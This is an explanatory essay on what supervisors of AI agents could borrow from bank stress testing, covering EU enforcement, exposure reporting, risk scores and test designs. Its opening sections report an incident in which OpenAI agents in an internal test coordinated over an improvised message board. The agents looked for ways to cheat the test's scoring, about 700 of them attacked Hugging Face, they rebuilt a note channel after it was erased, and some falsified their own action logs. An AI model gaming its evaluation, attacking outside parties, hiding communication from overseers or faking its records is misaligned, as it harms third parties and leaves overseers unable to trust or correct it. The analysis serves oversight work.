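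METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning and describes what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Roughly 1,200 agents used the improvised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. They looked together for ways to cheat the test's scoring, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly hoping to learn how the scoring worked.

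There had been signs of this for two months. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training runs had started leaving each other notes in the same service in May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the message board, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. After the outage in early July, OpenAI moved to a fresh copy of the service, which erased the old messages, and restarted the tests on 7 July. A day later the agents had found another way to leave notes. The research model that did most of this was trained while the earlier board existed, so the habit may have survived in the model after the messages were erased, whereas a bank's exposure disappears when the borrower repays.

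The spread doesn't look much like the illustrative epidemic. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted on the main board, and after six hours 76 had. If each case had led to a constant number of new cases, more agents should have joined in the second three hours than in the first, but only 23 did. Growth picked up again when OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July. The board worked like a supplier shared by all the agents, so the number of agents running and looking at it mattered more than how many recipients each one had.

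Joining the attack was a separate and faster process. The share of agents on the board who took part rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours of one agent showing that a first step had worked. Overall, 700 of the 1,200 agents took part. That is 58%, the same as in the illustrative example, but the match is a coincidence. Most of the other 500 were not using the board at the time.

The agents also didn't break down in a way a threshold could capture; they passed each other a plan that suited the goal they already had. METR had an AI system sort the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, allowing several for each. The system classified 97 as wanting information about the scoring or access to it, 25 as following another agent's assignment, and 21 as wanting to help their peers, though METR did not check this sorting in detail. Many agents recognised in their reasoning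 that the attack was outside their task, and at least one refused to take part.

### Shared models, shifting links and agents that react to tests

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran the same research model, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names as the main driver. This makes it hard to tell how much of the behaviour spread between agents and how much they shared from the start. METR found two agents that invented personal mailboxes on the board about five hours apart, apparently without either copying the other. Agents also understood very terse messages immediately, which METR suggests may be because they were instances of the same or similar models. Anyone estimating the rate of spread from the logs alone would count some of this shared behaviour as contagion.

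The distinction affects what an operator should do. Suppose 100 agents each have a 1% chance of a serious error today. If the errors are independent, about one agent makes an error on an average day, and the chance that more than five do is about one in 2,000. If all the errors come from one flaw in a shared model, the average is still one a day, but all 100 agents fail together on about one day in 100 and none fail on the other days. Neither cutting the links between agents nor adding more agents reduces this risk. Nagaraj and Lee prove a general version of this result, in which adding agents eventually stops reducing harm in the worst cases.

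Using different models would not remove every common cause. If each agent takes on a fraction λ of its peers' average harm, the group's average harm is multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − λ), which is 1.25 when λ is 0.2 and 2.5 when it is 0.6. If agents defer to each other more under pressure, they will all get worse at once, even if no two share a model. Nagaraj and Lee call this a conjecture that no experiment has tested. In Hansen and Lee's herding experiment, language models told to maximise profit began to follow the crowd in some cases, which suggests that λ depends on instructions.

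Links between AI agents can also change much faster than links between banks. A supervisor can work with bank exposures that are a few months old, although these do go out of date. The link between OpenAI's agents went from nothing to a thousand messages in three hours. A map drawn from the system's design would have shown no links between any of them. A map of permissions would change more slowly than a map of messages, but drawing a useful one here would have taken unusual foresight, because the agents could write on the board with only the permission they needed to install software.

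Nagaraj and Lee also point out that an AI system that detects a test may behave differently during it. They say banking has nothing comparable, which slightly overstates the difference, since banks learn to guess a test's scenario and rearrange their portfolios to pass, though they can't do so during the test. In July the agents wrongly assumed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions, and some worked on falsifying it. METR found faked entries in about 7% of the records. Those it found were all small trials, but it could not rule out having missed more careful fakes. An exposure map built from agents' own logs would be vulnerable to the same falsification.

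### What copying and rerunning agents can and can't show

Modellers of bank contagion have too few crises to test their work on, and they can't rerun 2008 with more capital at Lehman Brothers. Researchers studying AI agents can start the same agent a thousand times with the same instructions, plant an error, and change one link or one safeguard between runs. The experiments with planted errors rely on this. Repeated runs also let researchers estimate the most important number in the spreading example, the chance that an agent acts on a faulty message. If 30 out of 100 copies do so, the estimate is 30%, give or take about nine percentage points, so the whole range is just above the 20% tipping point. A thousand copies would narrow the margin to about three points.

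A rerun's accuracy depends on how well it reproduces the messages, tools and other agents that affect an agent's behaviour. Those other agents may belong to companies that won't lend them for a test. In July some of the most important behaviour appeared only after hundreds of agents had worked together for days, and five agents in a laboratory would probably not have shown it. A rerun also can't easily include an attacker who studies the new safeguards and changes tactics.

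Test conditions can also make results look worse or better. OpenAI says that the safeguards in its public products would have detected the July activity as unsafe. METR thought one type of safeguard would probably have blocked many of the actions, but did not investigate this. Rerunning the incident with the safeguards on would test these claims.

A rerun would require the model. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it and restricted researchers' access, so METR could not question the model that did most of the damage. Regulators who want reruns would need developers to keep such models available under secure conditions.

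Repeating one incident also doesn't show what the agents would have done in a different one. According to The Decoder, METR's questions for such investigations include whether an agent would have been willing to do something more severe in other circumstances, and whether the developer's fixes would address the cause. METR's own July investigation covered neither, and METR expects a full inquiry of that kind to take weeks or months.

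## What could a supervisor of AI agents copy from bank stress testing?

A supervisor of AI agents could easily copy the routine of a bank stress test by giving every firm the same scenario, collecting the results and looking at how the firms' reactions combine. But bank tests are effective because all banks measure their losses in the same unit and a supervisor can order a weak bank to hold a specific amount of extra capital. Neither has a working equivalent for AI agents. The European Union has new legal powers over AI developers, though by December 2026 it had mostly used them to ask individual companies for information.

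| Practice | What makes it work for banks | Nearest counterpart for AI agents at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | a bank needs a licence | EU powers over model developers |
| Reporting of exposures | regular returns in a standard form | developers' documents and incident reports |
| Common scenario | every bank faces the same recession | no established one |
| Common loss measure | the CET1 ratio | proposals only |
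| Repeated exercises | a test every year or two | evaluations of single models |
| Published results | figures that investors can compare | mostly developers' own reports |
| Power to demand capital | an order for a set amount | orders to correct, restrict or withdraw a model |

### Who can make firms answer?

A bank needs a licence to take deposits, so it can hardly refuse its supervisor's questions. Where authorities lack such power over firms, they rely on voluntary cooperation, as the Bank of England does with the private equity managers in its second system-wide exercise.

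The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission's AI Office some of this power over the developers of general-purpose AI models, which underlie chatbots and many AI agents. Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). If a developer's answers fall short, the office can evaluate the model, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In extreme cases the Commission could restrict a model or take it off the market, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

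The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Developers of models that the Act classes as a systemic risk got extra questions, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents there had been, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

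These questions go to one developer at a time, and the AI Office doesn't oversee every agent. If a developer builds an agent on its own model, the office oversees both, but if a travel company builds an agent on the same model, a national authority generally oversees that agent. When the two agents deal with each other, each authority sees only one end of the link. Researchers on bank contagion have the same problem with cross-border loans.

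Another gap, according to Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), is that systems a developer builds only for its own staff largely escape formal regulation, even though they often run on its most capable models. OpenAI's agents were in an internal test when they attacked Hugging Face. Mehta proposes collecting reports on such internal AI and passing them to experts who can respond. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security would receive the reports and CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, would assess them. Neither agency can force developers to report incidents, so he suggests starting with a voluntary pilot.

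Canada has proposed an international "technology stability board", modelled on the Financial Stability Board. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said in September that it would evaluate models before their release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. In December he would not say whether it would definitely go ahead, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). The Financial Stability Board monitors the financial system and makes recommendations, so a close copy would rely on national authorities to enforce its recommendations.

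### What would an exposure report contain?

Mehta notes that bank supervisors spent decades building reporting systems before they could measure how closely the largest banks were connected. For AI agents, the first difficulty is knowing which agent took an action and whose agent it was.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a controlled market for AI agents with its own rules of entry. It recommends giving each agent a cryptographic identifier in a central directory and linking that identifier to the owner's verified legal identity, including for agents that other agents create. A tamper-resistant log would record what each agent did and the main reasons for its decisions. The paper draws on earlier work by Chan and others on agent identifiers and traceable records.

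A supervisor could combine identifiers and logs into something like an exposure matrix. If a travel company's agent asks a hotel's agent to make a booking, the log shows both identifiers and the amount. The supervisor could add up such entries by owner to see how much each company's agents depend on another's. Without identifiers, the log would not show whose agents were involved.

The log covers only the channels that its designers know about, so it would have missed the message board that OpenAI's agents improvised in July. Tomašev and colleagues would reduce this risk by isolating the market, so that every route in or out is defined and monitored. The map would then be complete for as long as the isolation held. Their framework is also meant for a large future network of agents, so it doesn't describe what companies could report today.

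A simpler start would be to measure how much agents do in total. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools that agents can use, suggests tracking four things in payments: agents' share of all transactions, whether their activity is concentrated in particular markets or time windows, whether they act alike, and early signs of stress caused by agents. These figures could show that agents have become important enough to need a stress test, but not which company would be hit next.

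Mehta would also record what AI laboratories have in common, such as base models, training data, cloud providers and outside tools. A warning would go off if, for example, the same jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to ignore its safety rules) worked on models from two or more laboratories within a set period. This would catch some shared causes of failure that a matrix of links between agents leaves out.

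#### Would firms hand over the data?

Developers have commercial reasons to keep their methods secret, and a report on weak points would be useful to an attacker. System-wide bank exercises have the same problem. Banque de France and the Bank of England recommend that authorities make formal data-sharing agreements with each other, let firms comment on draft results, and publish only combined figures. Combined figures protect each firm less when they cover few firms. If a total covers two developers, each can subtract its own figure and learn the other's.

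Mehta would keep model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), user data and sensitive commercial details out of the reports. He also worries that a government could misuse the system, for instance to pressure laboratories that have fallen out of favour or to force them to build in back doors. To guard against this, he proposes legal limits on how officials use the data, a right to challenge decisions in court, and laws that expire unless the legislature renews them.

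Secrecy also makes the answers hard to check. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers complain that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Commission is building its own secure test environments, etailment reports, and the AI Office can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

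### One scenario, but in what unit?

Testing everyone against the same scenario is among the easier things to copy. A supervisor could have every company's agents read the same poisoned web page, or cut off a tool they all use, and compare the results.

Choosing how severe the scenario should be is harder. For its first system-wide exercise, the Bank of England chose a shock that would force most participants to act, but limited each price change to the largest ten-day move in that price's history, according to Banque de France and the Bank of England. AI agents have almost no history from which to set such limits, so a supervisor would have to rely mostly on judgement.

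Mehta offers three measures in place of the capital ratio. The first estimates how much damage a model could do if it went wrong:

effective compute-at-risk = computing power used in training × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems in the industry. Suppose a model trained with 100 units of computing power has an autonomy score of 0.9 and a reach of 0.1. Multiplying the three numbers gives a score of 9. A smaller model trained with 20 units, with the same autonomy but a reach of 1, scores 18, so it would need stricter controls.

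The score can understate the risk from a model that its developer wrongly believes is isolated, because a reach near zero gives a score near zero. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated in July, so they might have scored very low the day before the attack. Mehta proposes a small minimum reach for highly capable models and a new score whenever a model's connections change. But a small minimum would still have produced a low score, and OpenAI might not have rescored the agents because nobody there had planned the connection they found.

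The second measure adds up the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, with more weight for independent testers and for those with fuller access. The access weight is 1 for an hour with full access to the model's internals and 0.2 for an hour of only sending it prompts. Mehta calls these weights placeholders. The third measure scores how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure.

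All three are closer to a bank's risk-weighted assets, which set how much capital it needs, than to its losses or the capital it has left after a bad year. They are also harder to audit. A bank's assets must equal its debts plus its capital, so an auditor can look for a figure that doesn't fit, but there is no similar check for an autonomy score of 0.6.

Developers could also choose flattering scores, just as banks have used favourable assumptions in their own risk models. The latest Basel rules don't let a bank count its risk-weighted assets at less than 72.5% of the figure from the standard method. If the standard method gives 100 and the bank's own model gives 60, the bank must use 72.5. Mehta would give evaluators standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, and publish their scores next to the developer's own.

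Mehta accepts that the measures are estimates, and points out that banks' risk weights are too. That is a fair defence of using estimates, but supervisors can check risk weights on mortgages against decades of defaults. The AI measures have no such record yet, so Mehta proposes testing them in pilot exercises.

### How often to test, and what to publish

Banks' credit cycles last for years, so an annual test can keep up. Mehta puts the cycle for AI capabilities at weeks to quarters. An exercise that took 17 months, as the Bank of England's did, might report on models no longer in use. Supervisors would need some tests they could repeat quickly, perhaps each time a developer releases a major model.

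Publishing results also does less when investors cannot easily act on them. If a bank does badly in a test, lenders can charge it more the same day. Mehta notes that AI laboratories have no equivalent group of counterparties who continually reprice their risk. Insurers might partly fill the gap. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that insurers could charge more for riskier agents and keep those with weak controls out of the market by refusing to cover them.

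They also recommend hiding the exact triggers for intervention and changing them, because agents may learn to stay just under a known limit. Bank supervisors publish the scenario before banks run it, but a supervisor of AI agents would probably have to keep it secret until after the test, especially because models may recognise a test.

### What would an order for more capital become?

A supervisor can make a bank raise exactly the capital it needs to meet its requirement. An authority that can only withdraw an AI model can't match its response to the size of the problem, and may hesitate to act if thousands of companies depend on the model. The AI Office can demand corrections first, but it still needs a rule for how much correction a given result requires.

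Mehta would make the controls stricter as a model's scores worsen. A developer might have to isolate the model from networks, remove some of its tools, release it more slowly or pay for more independent audits. Developers whose failure would damage the whole industry would face extra requirements, as the largest banks do. Mehta would also tighten controls across the industry when capabilities were rising unusually fast. Bank regulators do something similar when they raise the countercyclical buffer, guided partly by how far credit has grown relative to national output.

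The closest equivalent to capital is a bond proposed by Tomašev and colleagues. An agent would deposit the bond before taking on high-risk tasks and lose it if an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently. The money would go to the victim or to an insurance pool. A bond of 100 could cover a mistaken payment of 60 but, like any money set aside for victims, it wouldn't stop the fault from spreading. The bond would mainly be useful for making owners more careful.

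Even careful operators may spend too little on safeguards. Suppose a safeguard costs an operator 10 and would prevent 6 of harm to the operator and 20 to others. The operator has no financial reason to buy it, although it would prevent 26 of harm in total. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, this kind of underinvestment grows the further a failure spreads. They see it as the economic case for macroprudential regulation of AI agents, and they think such rules should block irreversible actions in advance instead of relying on monitoring.

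Tomašev and colleagues rely more on stopping trouble as it spreads. Their market would have circuit breakers that respond to signs such as a sudden jump in transactions between agents. These might first slow the fastest agents or charge them more, and as a last step would pause everything non-essential. An earlier paper by Tomašev and others, *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), proposes automated overseers that watch the market in real time. These measures can limit how many agents a fault reaches, but some agents will already have acted on it. Operators therefore need both these measures and limits set in advance, with the strictest limits on payments, deletions and anything else they cannot undo.

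#### No lender of last resort

In a bank run, the central bank can keep a solvent bank running by lending to it until depositors calm down. Mehta points out that AI has no equivalent way to stop a misaligned system once it has spread, so more depends on preparation. Operators can pause agents, but unlike an emergency loan, a pause stops the services they provide. A company that has handed its payments to agents may then be unable to pay anyone.

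Mehta's plans for shutting down AI systems in an emergency would help. Large banks already have to write "living wills", which set out how authorities could wind them down. A similar plan for an AI model would list who depends on it, and could show that two services thought to be separate would both stop if the model were shut down. Backup systems, or staff who still know how to do the work, are probably the closest substitute for emergency lending.

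#### Could the test make things worse?

The most serious objection is that ratios, tiers and buffers could give false reassurance by making AI oversight look as rigorous as bank supervision without the data behind it. Mehta raises this objection and replies that he is copying the function of the bank rules, not their exact form, and that the pilots could show his measures to be wrong. That reply is convincing only if somebody decides in advance what result would count as failure. Stress tests found nothing alarming in Iceland's banks weeks before they collapsed, and those tests used far better data than any AI supervisor has now.

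*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) raises a more basic concern, that macroprudential tools address human failure rather than failures that emerge when agents interact. This matters for rules meant to change bankers' behaviour, but less for rules such as limits on exposure to a single counterparty, which cap losses whatever causes the counterparty to fail. A limit on how many critical services may depend on one AI model could work the same way.

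### Three designs for a test

Suppose 300 companies use AI agents to pay their suppliers. The agents run on four models, which serve 150, 80, 50 and 20 of the companies, and all the agents look up bank details with the same tool. An attacker then makes the tool return the wrong details.

An authority could use a **top-down model** to estimate the damage from its own data. For example, it might estimate that if 20% of agents act on the wrong details, 60 companies pay the attacker. It could rerun the estimate in an afternoon with a different rate or a new model. It would need a register of which agents use which tools, and tests of how often each model's agents accept a false answer. The estimate would leave out any link that isn't on the register and any behaviour that appears only when many agents interact.

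The authority could instead run an exercise that asks all 300 companies what they would do. Perhaps 200 would switch to the same backup tool, which can serve only 100. No company could have known this from its own plans, just as the funds in the Bank of England's exercise didn't know that banks would refuse to lend to them. The exercise would need developers and the companies that deploy the agents to cooperate, and it would miss companies that stay out.

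A company that uses an agent may have little idea what the agent would do in the scenario, so its answer covers only the human response. The bank exercise had this problem to a lesser degree, because a bank's treasurer can say roughly how they would respond. The authority could ask companies to run their agents through the scenario and submit the logs with their answers.

In a **reverse test**, the authority starts with a failure, such as 100 companies paying the attacker on the same day, and looks for the smallest faults that could cause it. If agents on every model are equally likely to accept the false details, a third of all agents would have to accept them. A flaw in the largest model alone would be enough if it made two-thirds of that model's agents accept them. A flaw in any other model could not cause the failure alone, because the next largest model serves only 80 companies. The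 authority would therefore examine the largest model first.

Bruneau and colleagues recommend reverse tests for times when risk indicators are low but weaknesses may be building up, which fits AI agents fairly well. A reverse test needs a clear definition of failure and a way to try many combinations of faults. Trying them should be easier with agents than with banks, because researchers can copy agents and run them again. But a reverse test finds only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to define, and it doesn't show how likely they are.

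| Design | Main requirement | What it would miss | Who could run it at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-down model | a register of agents, tools and links | unrecorded links and new group behaviour | nobody, without a register |
| Exercise with companies | cooperation and secure data sharing | absent firms and reactions that firms can't predict | an authority with enough volunteers |
| Reverse test | a defined failure and agents to rerun | failures nobody defined, and how likely they are | a developer, or the AI Office on a small scale |

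The AI Office could begin with a reverse test, since it has the power to evaluate models and is building a place to do so. Its first test might cover copies of one developer's agents and a few shared tools. The faults it found could then become the scenario for an exercise with the companies that use those agents. The companies' logs and answers would supply some of the data that a top-down model needs.

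Financial firms would suit that exercise because their supervisors can already demand answers from them. British authorities were expected to designate major AI providers as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*. This would bring the providers partly under financial regulation, so one exercise could include both the firms that use the agents and the companies that supply the models.
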